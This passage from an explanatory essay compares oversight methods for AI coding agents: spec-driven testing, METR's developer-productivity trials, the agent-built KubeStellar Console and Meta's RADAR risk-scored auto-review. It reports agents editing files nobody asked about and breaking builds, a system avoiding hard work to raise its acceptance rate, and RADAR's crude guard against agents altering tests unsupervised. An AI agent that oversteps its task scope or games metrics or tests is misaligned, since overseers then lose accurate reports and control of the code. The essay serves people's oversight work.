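Rehan wrote two versions of a specification for each of four agents, which handled customer support, data analysis, incident response and expense approval. The second version made two or three linked changes to the first. The system ran three times on each version, for 24 runs in all. A run succeeded, or "compiled" in Rehan's terms, if the prompt passed every visible test within the allowed attempts.

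| Result | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Hidden tests passed, in successful runs | 97% | 78% |
| Planted faults caught, in successful runs | 96% | 100% |
| Average cost, in successful runs | $2.32 | $2.81 |

The second versions started from the finished prompts of the first. Rehan attributes two of the five failures to contradictory tests and three to running out of attempts. Most failed runs were only one or two tests short, and one passed 52 of 53. In some, fixing one test broke another, and fixing that one broke the first again. Rehan traces this to ambiguous wording in the specification.

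Rehan expects that more attempts or a clarification from a person would have made these runs succeed. But if two tests contradict each other, no prompt can pass both, so more attempts can't help and somebody has to decide what the specification means. Such a failure is useful to the team because it exposes the ambiguity before release.

The fall from 92% to 58% may be partly luck. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the two versions were equally hard. The lower pass rate on hidden tests is more worrying because it concerns runs that appeared to succeed. A team that saw only the visible tests would have released agents that failed about a fifth of the hidden tests, and nearly half in the worst run. The updated agents still passed 97% of the tests for old behaviour that was supposed to stay the same, so the failures probably came mostly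 from the new rules.

Most software work involves changing existing software, so the second-version results are the better guide to everyday use. They come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model more than a year old, and current models may well do better. Rehan didn't compare TDAD with other methods or test the hidden tests and mutation testing separately, so it's unclear how much each part contributes.

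### Three teams before and after Spec Kit

Farrag's pilot is the closest thing to a test of Spec Kit in ordinary work. Fourteen engineers, all with at least three years of experience, took part across three web projects at one company: a business dashboard, a consumer application and a set of internal tools. For two months they used AI tools as before, with ordinary written tickets. For the next two months each project had a constitution, and changes of medium or high impact had to go through the specify, plan and tasks steps. Low-impact changes were exempt, so the teams were using a simple tiered rule.

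| Measure | Before | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead time per feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Late hotfixes per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Rollbacks per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Churn (changed lines reverted within two weeks) | 12–18% | 6–10% |

Writing the specification and plan took 45–90 minutes per medium-sized feature. Farrag also repeats a claim that Spec Kit cuts the human effort of preparing requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to 15 minutes, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed it.

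All four measures improved, but the pilot can't show that Spec Kit was the cause. No control group worked without it in the same months, and Farrag acknowledges that better AI models or a seasonal change in workload could explain the difference. Farrag also collected the figures retrospectively and gives them only as approximate ranges. The engineers knew which phase they were in, and a team may be more careful for a while after adopting any new process.

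Even if Spec Kit caused the whole improvement, it is unclear how much time it saved. Farrag estimates that each hotfix takes a senior engineer two to four hours. At the midpoint of each range, the teams avoided about 2.5 hotfixes per sprint, or 5–10 hours of work. Writing specifications for between 3 and 13 medium features would take the same amount of time. Fourteen engineers could easily build more than three in a sprint, so specifications may take more time to write than they save on hotfixes alone. Fewer rollbacks and less rework would save more time, though the senior engineers reported that their work had shifted from inspecting code to specifying it, even where the total effort stayed about the same.

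### Is this waterfall planning again?

In waterfall development, a team finishes the requirements for a whole system, then the design, then the code. Users may not see anything until the end, when an early mistake is expensive to fix. Farrag cites Gojko Adzic, who has described specification-first development as "the Revenge of Waterfall or BDD Taken to a New Level". (BDD, behaviour-driven development, is an older practice of agreeing on examples of how software should behave.)

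Farrag replies that teams keep checking these specifications against the code and can change them, whereas waterfall freezes them. The tools are meant to work this way, but the size of the specification probably matters more. If the shop spends an hour specifying the password reset and has working code by the evening, a wrong assumption wastes about a day. If it spends three months specifying an entire new checkout, it has most of the problems of waterfall, even though an agent writes the code.

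Böckeler similarly argues that small, iterative steps have historically been the best way to stay in control of software, and doubts that long specifications fit this approach. Orint and Hirning (2026) report in *Engineering the Frontier Firm* that when Microsoft's internal IT organisation let its engineers adopt AI tools as they liked, individuals became faster but teams did not. They think this happened because intent is lost when one person hands work to another, and the organisation now has people agree on a specification before an agent starts. This is Microsoft's account of its own practice, and Microsoft owns GitHub. The two views are compatible as long as each specification covers a small piece of work.

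### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Farrag cites a survey in which 10% of practitioners said they hand quality checks back to the AI tool that wrote the code. The same misreading can then end up in both the code and its tests.

TDAD uses different agents to write the tests and revise the prompt, so the agent revising the prompt can't fit the tests to its own work. The agents can still share a misunderstanding. Rehan used the same model in every role, and the same agent wrote both the visible and the hidden tests. Suppose the shop's specification says that a reset link expires "at the end of the day". The model might take this to mean midnight at the company's headquarters in all the tests and the code, and a customer in another time zone would find a new link already expired.

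Mutation testing doesn't solve this, because it finds missing tests rather than wrong ones. If the tests wrongly check for midnight at headquarters, they will still fail when a planted fault changes the hour, so the mutation score will be high.

Someone who knows what the shop wants has to check the expected results before the agent starts. Reading every test would be slow, since Rehan's customer service agent typically had 47 visible and 45 hidden tests for a decision tree with only 12 points. A reviewer could instead read a plain list of inputs and expected outcomes, starting with the cases where the system must refuse. For the reset, those are used links, expired links and other people's links.

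### Specifications that go out of date

Suppose customers complain about slow email and a developer extends the life of reset links from 30 minutes to two hours. The test for expired links fails, so the developer updates it. Nothing forces anyone to update R3. Six months later another developer runs *converge*, and the agent may report the two-hour limit as unfinished work and change it back.

Böckeler writes that once the code exists, a team can discard the specification, update it along with the feature, or treat it as the real source and regenerate the code whenever it changes. Although GitHub spoke of living documents, Böckeler judged that its Spec Kit in practice supported discarding specifications, because it created a separate branch (a parallel copy of the project) for each one. GitHub now advises teams with existing projects to update the specification files whenever the intended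 behaviour changes, but people still have to remember to do so.

In principle, regenerating the code would remove the problem. Böckeler tried this with an early version of a tool from the company Tessl and got different code from the same specification on different runs. Böckeler kept making the specification more specific to get more repeatable code, and was reminded how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous one.

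InfoQ's *Spec Driven Development* proposes continuous enforcement, in which automatic checks keep comparing the system with its specification, and acknowledges that this demands new discipline from engineers. Enforcement works for whatever a machine can check. The shop could therefore keep the tests permanently and treat the prose as temporary, except for the reasons behind decisions, which tests record badly. Deleting everything would bring back a problem that *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) describes in unplanned AI coding, where the developer's intent exists only in a chat session and colleagues and later agents can't find it.

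The same study found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all first added in 2025 or later. It also notes that nobody had yet examined the modern practice broadly. The files show that many developers are trying the method, but most are too recent to show how well teams maintain specifications over several years.

### Heavy process for small fixes

In Böckeler's best-known example, Amazon's specification tool, Kiro, was asked to fix a small bug and produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Böckeler compared this to cracking a nut with a sledgehammer. One of the stories required a function to handle edge cases "gracefully", which no test could check as written.

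Spec Kit did little better on a modest feature, a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. It generated so many repetitive files that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. Böckeler never finished the feature, but estimated that ordinary AI-assisted coding would have delivered it in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review the results. This was one experienced engineer's trial of tools from September 2025, with no measurements, but it shows that using the same process for problems of every size can create too much review work for a modest feature.

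GitHub has since added an optional three-step workflow for bugs: assess the cause, fix it, and test the fix. Spec Kit's developers don't put all of their own changes through the full process either. Small fixes can go through ordinary review and testing.

That exemption is sensible for most small fixes, but size alone shouldn't decide which fixes qualify. The one-line change that lets support staff open customers' orders is smaller than Böckeler's bug, but it still needs its four access tests before the agent edits the line. The shop can skip the user stories and the plan, which would only produce several files about a single condition.

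## New and mature codebases: METR's trials and KubeStellar

Farrag's guide treats a mature codebase as a reason for more specification. This seems prudent, since established code has more users to harm and more conventions to break. But it often also has thousands of tests and strict written rules, which could justify less review. Most of the evidence on AI tools in mature code is about speed. The best-known result is from a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced developers took longer with AI than without it.

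### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

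Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks first and measuring the time each one took:

*S* = (*average time with AI allowed* ÷ *average time without AI*) − 1

Over 246 tasks, *S* was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for that. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A team that decides how to use AI by asking its engineers whether it helps may therefore get the wrong answer.

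The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in 74 screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

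Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, but the model had no access to that information. Because familiarity varies between developers, a newcomer to the same project might have benefited from AI. The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers had more experience.

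These developers already oversaw the AI's work closely. They read most of its code themselves, and someone else on the project then usually reviewed it. The researchers saw little difference in quality between pull requests with and without AI, which suggests that the developers spent time correcting the AI's mistakes instead of leaving them in the code. The trial did not vary the amount of review, so its results can't be used to estimate how many defects a lighter process would have let through.

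It also can't show whether AI does better in new code, because all the projects were mature. Developers chose which tasks to submit and had to split any that would take longer than about two hours. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls leaving out large, open-ended work on new code, where AI might have helped more.

### What had changed by 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

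| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures.

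Some of the new recruits worked on smaller, newer projects. If AI saves more time in new code, the recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, but they gained less. The difference could easily be chance, and the two groups differed in other ways, so this isn't good evidence that AI works better in mature code either.

More recent work does not replace the 19% figure. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot measures the difference between the two models rather than the effect of having AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times, but warned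 that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

The 19% slowdown therefore reflects the tools of early 2025. AI probably speeds up developers in mature projects now, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

Faster models may still break unwritten conventions. METR asked maintainers of three established projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, whether they would merge AI-written changes. They rejected some changes that had passed the tests. Their reasons were that the code was poor, broke something else or didn't solve the problem. METR also mixed in human-written changes that these projects had already merged, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Even people who know a mature project well disagree about what belongs in it, so its tests and written rules can't fully determine which changes to merge.

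### The Copilot trial on new code

Peng and colleagues' 2023 Copilot experiment found a speed-up, and METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown. The two trials differed in almost every way, so comparing them doesn't show that AI helps in new code and hinders in old code.

| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Written from scratch | Projects about ten years old |
| Task | One basic web server in JavaScript | 246 real bugs, features and other tasks |
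| Standard | Pass tests that the developer could see | Satisfy the developer and usually a reviewer |
| AI tool | GitHub Copilot, with a model weaker than GPT-4 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Developers | 95, with no existing code to know | 16, with years of experience in the code |
| Result | 55.8% faster | 19% slower |

Several of these differences could each explain much of the gap. Simple web servers are common in models' training data, so the task suited AI unusually well. Participants could see the tests their code had to pass and had no unwritten standards to meet. METR's developers were hard to speed up because they knew their code thoroughly, an advantage nobody in the Copilot trial had.

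A third trial shows how hard it is to place a task on a scale from new to mature. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers what they describe as a complex, enterprise-grade task. Becker and colleagues nevertheless group this trial with those on newer code. Engineers with AI were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error.

To isolate the effect of maturity, researchers would need to have the same developers do comparable tasks in new and mature code with the same tools, and randomize whether AI is allowed in each. The effect would be the difference between the two values of *S*. Even this study would measure speed, not defects.

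### A new project that agents kept breaking

KubeStellar Console gives a more direct view of oversight in new code, though it is only one project. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across groups of computers, called clusters, and the console lets people manage several clusters from one screen. Andy Anderson of IBM Research started it from scratch in December 2025, with coding agents and no human team. In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026), he describes two exhilarating weeks in which features that would normally take days took hours.

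Then builds started to break. The agents repeated architectural mistakes from earlier sessions, edited files Anderson hadn't mentioned, and often broke three things while fixing one. He was soon spending more time reviewing and reverting changes than he would have spent writing the code himself. The agents had no memory of earlier decisions, and nothing in the project recorded them. The codebase was only weeks old, so legacy code can't have been the cause.

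In the third and fourth weeks he wrote rules for the agents to read at the start of every session, such as always running the build before committing a change. He also wrote a guide to the dashboard's panels that covered about 90% of his reasons for rejecting AI-written changes. The agents stopped repeating the same mistakes, but he couldn't tell how well they were doing overall.

Anderson spent the next four weeks mainly on tests, which he considers the best investment of the project. He added 32 sets of nightly tests and raised coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, to 91%. One test of dragging and dropping passed only 85% of the time, even when nothing was wrong. A person would run it again, but here the result decided whether a change could merge, so the test would have blocked about one good change in seven. Automatic retries would also have been risky, because they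 can let through intermittent faults. He spent three days tracing the problem to the timing of an animation.

He let the system act on its own measurements only after this. It counted how many changes of each kind he merged and shifted effort towards the successful kinds. By the fourth month, agents were finding problems and preparing fixes overnight for him to approve. In April 2026 he added Hive, which runs several agents at once and can merge their work without his approval.

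### Anderson's six levels

Anderson turned this experience into a model with six levels. A project moves up by adding ways to detect and correct mistakes, whatever AI tool it uses.

| Level | What the project adds | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Nothing beyond prompts | Start and review every piece of work |
| 2. Instructed | Rules that agents read every session | Write the rules |
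| 3. Measured | Tests, error monitoring and acceptance rates | Interpret the results |
| 4. Adaptive | Automatic responses to those results | Set the thresholds |
| 5. Semi-automated | Agents that find problems and propose fixes | Approve each change |
| 6. Fully autonomous | Several agents that also merge and revert | Set policy and audit afterwards |

Even level 6 includes a form of tiered oversight. The team lists high-risk parts of the code, and a person must review any change to them, however confident the agent is.

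Anderson says that no project can skip a level, but he observed one project that climbed the levels in order. That doesn't show what would have happened to a team that wrote its tests before its rules. It does make sense that a team needs reliable tests before it lets test results decide what merges.

He also argues that the surrounding tests and rules matter much more than the choice of model. The project merged 16 changes a day in January and 81 a day in April, and he notes that the model did not change during April's surge. But he had also started running more agents at once, which would raise the count even if the tests had no effect.

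Written rules and tests can also preserve a poor decision. One user reported that the console marked a cluster as healthy while programs on it were failing to start. Within ten minutes the system replied that this was correct because "healthy" describes the machines, not the programs. Anderson considers this a success because the project's tests and documentation contained the distinction. A maintainer might have considered whether the word misleads people and needs changing.

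### What the 81% acceptance rate counts

In an article for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, Anderson reported that the acceptance rate for pull requests settled at around 81% over 82 days. His later paper gives 86.3% over 100 days, from 4,499 merged pull requests and 713 that someone or something closed without merging:

*acceptance rate* = *merged* ÷ (*merged* + *closed without merging*) = 4,499 ÷ 5,212

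This measures how often changes passed the project's own checks, so a change counts as a success even if someone had to fix a defect in it the next day.

The average also combines sources with very different acceptance rates. The project merged only 320 of 859 pull requests from GitHub Copilot, or 37%. If it closed the other 539 without merging them, the acceptance rate for pull requests from all other sources was about 96%. Many of those pull requests presumably came from Anderson's own sessions with Claude Code, where he could correct the agent before it submitted anything.

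The system can also raise the acceptance rate by avoiding difficult work. The project had merged 11 changes in the "operator" category and closed 129, so the system stopped attempting changes of that kind. This would increase the rate without improving any code, though it may well have been a sensible use of computing time.

A merge also doesn't imply careful review. At April's pace of 81 merges a day, Anderson would have had about six minutes for each if he had reviewed them all himself in an eight-hour day. Hive's record is too short to show whether the automatic checks are enough without him. In its first week, Hive merged just over 20 changes autonomously and caused no incidents in live use. Even if one in ten such changes caused an incident, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 changes.

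Anderson acknowledges that he is reporting on a single project with one maintainer, that a dashboard is neither safety-critical nor especially complex, and that his account does not include projects that tried the same approach and failed. The case is good evidence that agents can quickly make a mess of new code, but weaker evidence that his remedies would work elsewhere.

### Would the same methods work in legacy code?

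Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, one of whom doubted that his team's way of working with AI would transfer to older systems that had grown over the years. He was the software architect and chief technology officer of a small team that makes enterprise software. The team's rules for using AI were informal, but its methods were involved. He estimated that two thirds of the time went into refining specifications. Three planning agents proposed approaches and another ranked them, and developers watched the work step by step so that they could interrupt early. He attributed the team's success to a modern, consistent codebase with little legacy code.

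An engineer at an industrial technology company gave a plausible reason. Old repositories contain inconsistent patterns and undocumented assumptions, so an agent may copy a pattern that the team abandoned long ago. For example, the online shop's checkout might round prices in three ways, only one of which is still correct. An agent that searches the code will find all three and could copy an outdated one, which a developer who has been there for years would know to avoid.

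New code can run into the same problems if a team doesn't review it. An engineering manager at an energy company described a project in which AI-written changes built up for months faster than people could check them. By the time the team noticed the architectural problems, it had to rebuild a substantial feature from scratch. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found signs of the same pressure on reviewers in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

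Stolze and Strässle conclude that teams now spread oversight across three layers: specifications and rules that guide the agent, automatic checks that can reject its work, and human judgement. One engineer wanted every important rule in the automatic checks. Others stressed that some architectural decisions can't be written as rules. The chief technology officer varied his demands with the stakes. In his view, nobody needs to understand every line of a short-lived prototype, but someone must understand every statement in a database migration.

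The study can't show how common these practices are, because all five interviewees came from one Swiss institute's alumni network. A single researcher also analysed the interviews, and one interviewee later became a co-author. The study is still useful on the word "maturity", which Stolze and Strässle avoid because it suggests a steady progression that their interviews don't support. Anderson, by contrast, bases a whole model on such a progression.

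### Two meanings of maturity

The disagreement arises partly because people use "mature" in two senses. A codebase can be mature because it has accumulated conventions and other people and software rely on it, or because it has good tests and rules. METR's projects were mature in the first sense, while KubeStellar Console, after only four months, was mature mainly in the second.

Conventions make a change more likely to contain a mistake, especially if they are unwritten, and dependants increase the harm a mistake can do, but tests and enforced rules catch mistakes before release. An old codebase may have many or few of each, so a team can't judge from its age alone how much oversight a change needs.

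The earlier expected-loss formula, which multiplies the probability of a serious defect (*p*) by the resulting loss (*L*), can include both. If automatic checks catch a share *c* of such defects, the expected loss that remains is

*p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

and a reviewer who catches half of the remaining defects saves half of it. Suppose half an hour of review costs the shop £30. With invented figures, the saving for four parts of the shop's code might look like this:

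| Code | *p* | *L* | *c* | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loyalty page, few tests | 10% | £300 | 10% | £13.50 |
| New loyalty page, good tests | 10% | £300 | 80% | £3 |
| Old checkout, few tests | 20% | £5,000 | 10% | £450 |
| Old checkout, good tests | 20% | £5,000 | 80% | £100 |

Good tests reduce the value of review by the same proportion for the checkout and the loyalty page. But the well-tested checkout is still worth reviewing and the untested loyalty page is not, because much more depends on the checkout. The untested checkout could justify far more than half an hour of review.

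The calculation assumes that reviewers are as good at finding mistakes that tests miss as at finding other mistakes. The ones that tests miss may be harder to find, but they may also be the kind that an experienced colleague notices, such as rounding a price the wrong way.

### Moving a change between tiers

Unwritten conventions and large numbers of dependants should both move a change to a higher level of oversight, but they call for different checks. If the main danger is breaking an unwritten convention, someone who knows that part of the code should write the specification and preferably review the change too. Interface tests and a gradual release will help more when the main danger is the number of dependants.

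The shop's old delivery-date function has both problems. The team wants it to skip public holidays, but the warehouse and the customer emails also use its results, and hardly any tests cover it. Before the agent edits anything, the developer can run the function on a thousand past orders and save the dates it returns. After the edit, only orders close to a public holiday should have different dates. If any other order's date changes, the agent has broken something. This check takes little time and improves test coverage of the code the agent will change.

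Good tests and rules can move a change to a lighter review tier, but only for the failures they detect. Mutation testing the relevant code gives a better estimate of how many mistakes the tests catch than coverage does, since tests that run 91% of the code can still miss more than 9% of mistakes. The team should also check that the tests give the same result every time. A change that edits the tests or rules themselves should not move down, since it could weaken the protection that the lighter tier relies on.

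Teams also shouldn't reduce oversight where a failure would do serious harm, so the one-line change to who can open customers' orders keeps its strict checks. With good tests, they can safely skip a second person's line-by-line reading of, say, a change to how search results are sorted.

New code with few users can start in a light tier because its failures, even if frequent, do little harm. KubeStellar was roughly in this position in its first weeks, when the broken builds took up Anderson's time but harmed few other people. A team should use this period to write down its conventions and build its tests, because agents can shorten it by building a codebase quickly. KubeStellar Console accumulated 5,435 commits, or saved sets of edits, in 100 days, while METR's ten-year-old projects had about 20,000 on average. By February an outside user was already requesting features. A sensible time to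 reassess the tier is when the first customer or other system starts to depend on the code, however new the code is.

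## Meta: risk scores that decide who reviews

A small team can choose the tier of each change by hand, but Meta has far too many changes for that. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, changes per developer rose 51% and lines of code per human-merged change rose 106%. Together these would mean about three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to coding agents. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

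Meta's answer is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which picks out low-risk changes and lets them merge without waiting for a reviewer.

### From submission to merge

Most changes have to pass every stage to merge automatically. A failure at any stage sends the change to a human reviewer.

1. RADAR checks whether a person or a bot submitted the change. If a developer submits code that an AI tool wrote, it may well count as human-authored.
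2. Hard exclusions remove changes that always need a person. These include changes to open-source code, changes that already require additional reviews, and anything within the scope of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), the US law on financial reporting by public companies.
3. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious fault in live use. The change goes on only if its score is low enough for its source.
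4. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety or risk. Deleting unused code, reformatting and adding tests count as safe. Bugs, security holes and large structural changes count as risky, and one risk signal is enough to stop the change. The model's confidence must also be at least 8 out of 10.
5. Deterministic validation covers automatic checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as continuous integration. The paper says little about what else it includes.

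Bots fall into three groups. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes the same edit everywhere, such as renaming a function in a thousand files. Someone approves the program once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. In an AI codemod, a model writes each edit and may write it differently each time, so RADAR checks every change. The third group comes from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from runbooks, which are saved prompts for one kind of job, and each runbook must qualify individually.

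The AI review's confidence score deserves some suspicion. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) rejected asking a language model to write down a risk number when they described how Meta built the Diff Risk Score in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. They thought the numbers would be unreliable because a model has no consistent scale across different changes. Models have improved since then, but Adams and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 8 out of 10 or how often changes with that score turn out to be faulty.

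### What the risk score predicts

Meta first used the Diff Risk Score during code freezes, when it holds back changes to avoid outages in busy periods such as Black Friday. With the score, Meta could hold back only the risky changes. Meta (2025) reported that during one partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on live systems.

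When Abreu and colleagues wrote, Meta was using a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula. Its inputs were roughly a dozen facts about each change, including how many files it touched, how many people had edited those files, whether an earlier change to the same file had caused an incident, and whether the code belonged to a critical service. These overlap with scope, codebase maturity and consequence in Farrag's guide, although Meta chose them largely because they predicted incidents. The formula couldn't analyze the code itself, so it might flag a change that only added a comment because an earlier change to the file had caused an incident.

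Abreu and colleagues then trained a language model on past changes, labeled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The model predicts the label from a change's title, test plan and code, and the probability it gives to 1 is the risk score. Meta investigates every incident to find its cause, so the labels are probably more accurate than in most research of this kind, where researchers have to guess them from later bug fixes.

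The researchers tested both versions on 181,052 changes from the second half of 2023, with 305 incidents, a rate of about 0.17%.

| Changes held back | Incidents caught by the formula | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model is clearly better than chance, which would catch 5%, 10% and 50% of the incidents. But it placed 11.5% of them, about 35, in the safer half. Its training data also ended in May 2023, before coding agents were writing much of Meta's code. Abreu and colleagues warned that accuracy might fall without retraining, and agents may make mistakes that people rarely made.

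The score estimates the probability *p* in the expected-loss formula but not the loss *L*. A one-hour outage and the permanent loss of customers' records would each count as one incident in the training data. A change with a tiny chance of a disastrous failure could therefore score as very safe, so Meta needs the hard exclusions as well.

### Different thresholds for different sources

RADAR expresses the score as a percentile. A threshold of P5 admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk, while P50 admits the safer half.

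| Source | Default threshold | A change at the 30th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | P5 | Goes to a reviewer |
| AI bot or runbook without special approval | P20 | Goes to a reviewer |
| RACER runbook with a strong record | P50 | Goes on to AI review |
| Deterministic codemod | None | Skips AI review too |

Human authors face the strictest threshold, probably because their work varies more than a runbook's. A runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so its past results help predict how its next change will turn out, while a developer might fix a spelling mistake in the morning and rewrite the login system in the afternoon. The human category also includes code that developers wrote with AI tools, so much of Meta's AI-written product code probably faces P5 rather than P50.

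Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds. One of them, which the paper calls OrgA, sets the limit for bots so loosely that the score hardly matters and the AI reviewer does most of the work. (Elsewhere the paper gives OrgA the P20 and P50 limits, so it may have changed its policy.)

Percentiles only rank changes against each other, so if agents made every change at Meta twice as risky, half would still fall below P50. RADAR might let those changes through, depending on how often Meta recalculates the percentiles, which Adams and colleagues don't discuss. A fixed limit on the estimated probability would let fewer changes through as risk rose, provided the estimates reflected the added risk.

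### A dead-code removal and a financial report

Suppose a RACER runbook finds a function that seems unused and submits a change to delete it. The runbook has a strong record, the code is outside the hard exclusions, and the change's risk score is at the 30th percentile, so it qualifies for P50. The AI reviewer identifies the change as a dead-code removal and finds no risk signals, and the automatic checks pass. The change then waits for a set period and merges if nobody rejects it.

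If a newer runbook had submitted the same deletion, it would have failed the P20 threshold and gone to a reviewer. It would have failed the P5 threshold if a developer had submitted it.

Suppose a developer corrects how a financial report rounds revenue. The edit changes one character, and the risk score puts it among the safest 1% of changes at Meta. RADAR still sends it to a person because the code is subject to SOX. The possible consequences outweigh the edit's small scope, much as they would under the override for Farrag's guide. But the rule works only if someone has correctly marked the code as subject to SOX, and it covers only dangers Meta has already listed. The online shop's one-line permission check wouldn't count as financial reporting. Unless Meta already required extra review for such code, RADAR would have to rely on the risk score and the AI reviewer, which does look for authentication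 bypasses.

The dead-code removal isn't quite safe either. Some programs build a function's name while they run and then call it, so a search of the code would find no use of the function. An AI reviewer could easily make the same mistake as the agent. Running the code is a better check, and another Meta system does this. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests designed to fail, which a model writes for each change. One of the system's two workflows assumes that the change is a bug and looks for any difference in behaviour between the old code and the new.

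For most changes, the results of such a test need interpretation, because a new feature is supposed to change behaviour. Thummala and colleagues use rules and several language models to filter out false alarms, and people still review some of the rest. Deleting dead code should not change behaviour, so almost any difference would be a good reason to stop the merge.

### How a runbook earns trust

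A RACER runbook qualifies for automatic merging based on its results over the previous 60 days. It must have caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged enough changes for that record to be meaningful. RADAR then caps how many of the runbook's changes can merge automatically each day. The caps range from 10 to 2,000, and Meta raises them for runbooks with good safety records.

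A runbook can lose this trust if its 60-day record includes an incident or a high revert rate. Meta can pause a runbook after an incident or block it permanently. A runbook with a history of reverts can't merge its changes automatically, even if a runbook with a better record could merge identical ones. RADAR also rejects runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to keep agents from altering tests unsupervised. This safeguard is crude, because a runbook with another name could still edit tests.

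How much does a clean record prove? If a runbook were exactly as risky as the average change in the 2023 data, each change would have a 0.17% chance of causing an incident. The chance of no incidents in *n* changes would then be

(1 − 0.0017)^*n*

which is 84% for 100 changes and 36% for 600. A runbook that merges ten changes a day makes 600 in 60 days, so a clean record wouldn't even show that it was safer than average. It would take about 1,800 changes to get the chance below 5%. Adams and colleagues don't say what minimum Meta uses. Reverts and rejections are presumably much more common than incidents, so they are more useful for judging a small runbook.

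Another weakness of a record built under human review is that reviewers catch some of a runbook's mistakes, so the lack of incidents may not last once they stop reading its changes. The limit on rejections is meant to deal with this, but reviewers at Meta don't always reject a change they dislike. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a trial in which adding a reviewer to risky changes led to more comments and more abandoned changes, but no significant difference in rejections. Only 59% of RACER's changes merged without human revisions at the time of the RADAR study. Counting how often reviewers had to correct a runbook's work would be a stricter test than counting rejections.

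The 60-day record also covers the runbook only as it was during that period. If Meta rewrites the prompt or switches models, the old results may no longer apply, and it would be sensible to start again at a low cap. The paper doesn't mention a rule requiring this.

### Merging first and reviewing afterwards

For human-authored changes, RADAR has an option between full review and none. A change that passes the checks for human authors can merge at once, and a colleague reviews it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't specify, to decide whether to cancel that later review. The author can always choose to wait for a review before merging.

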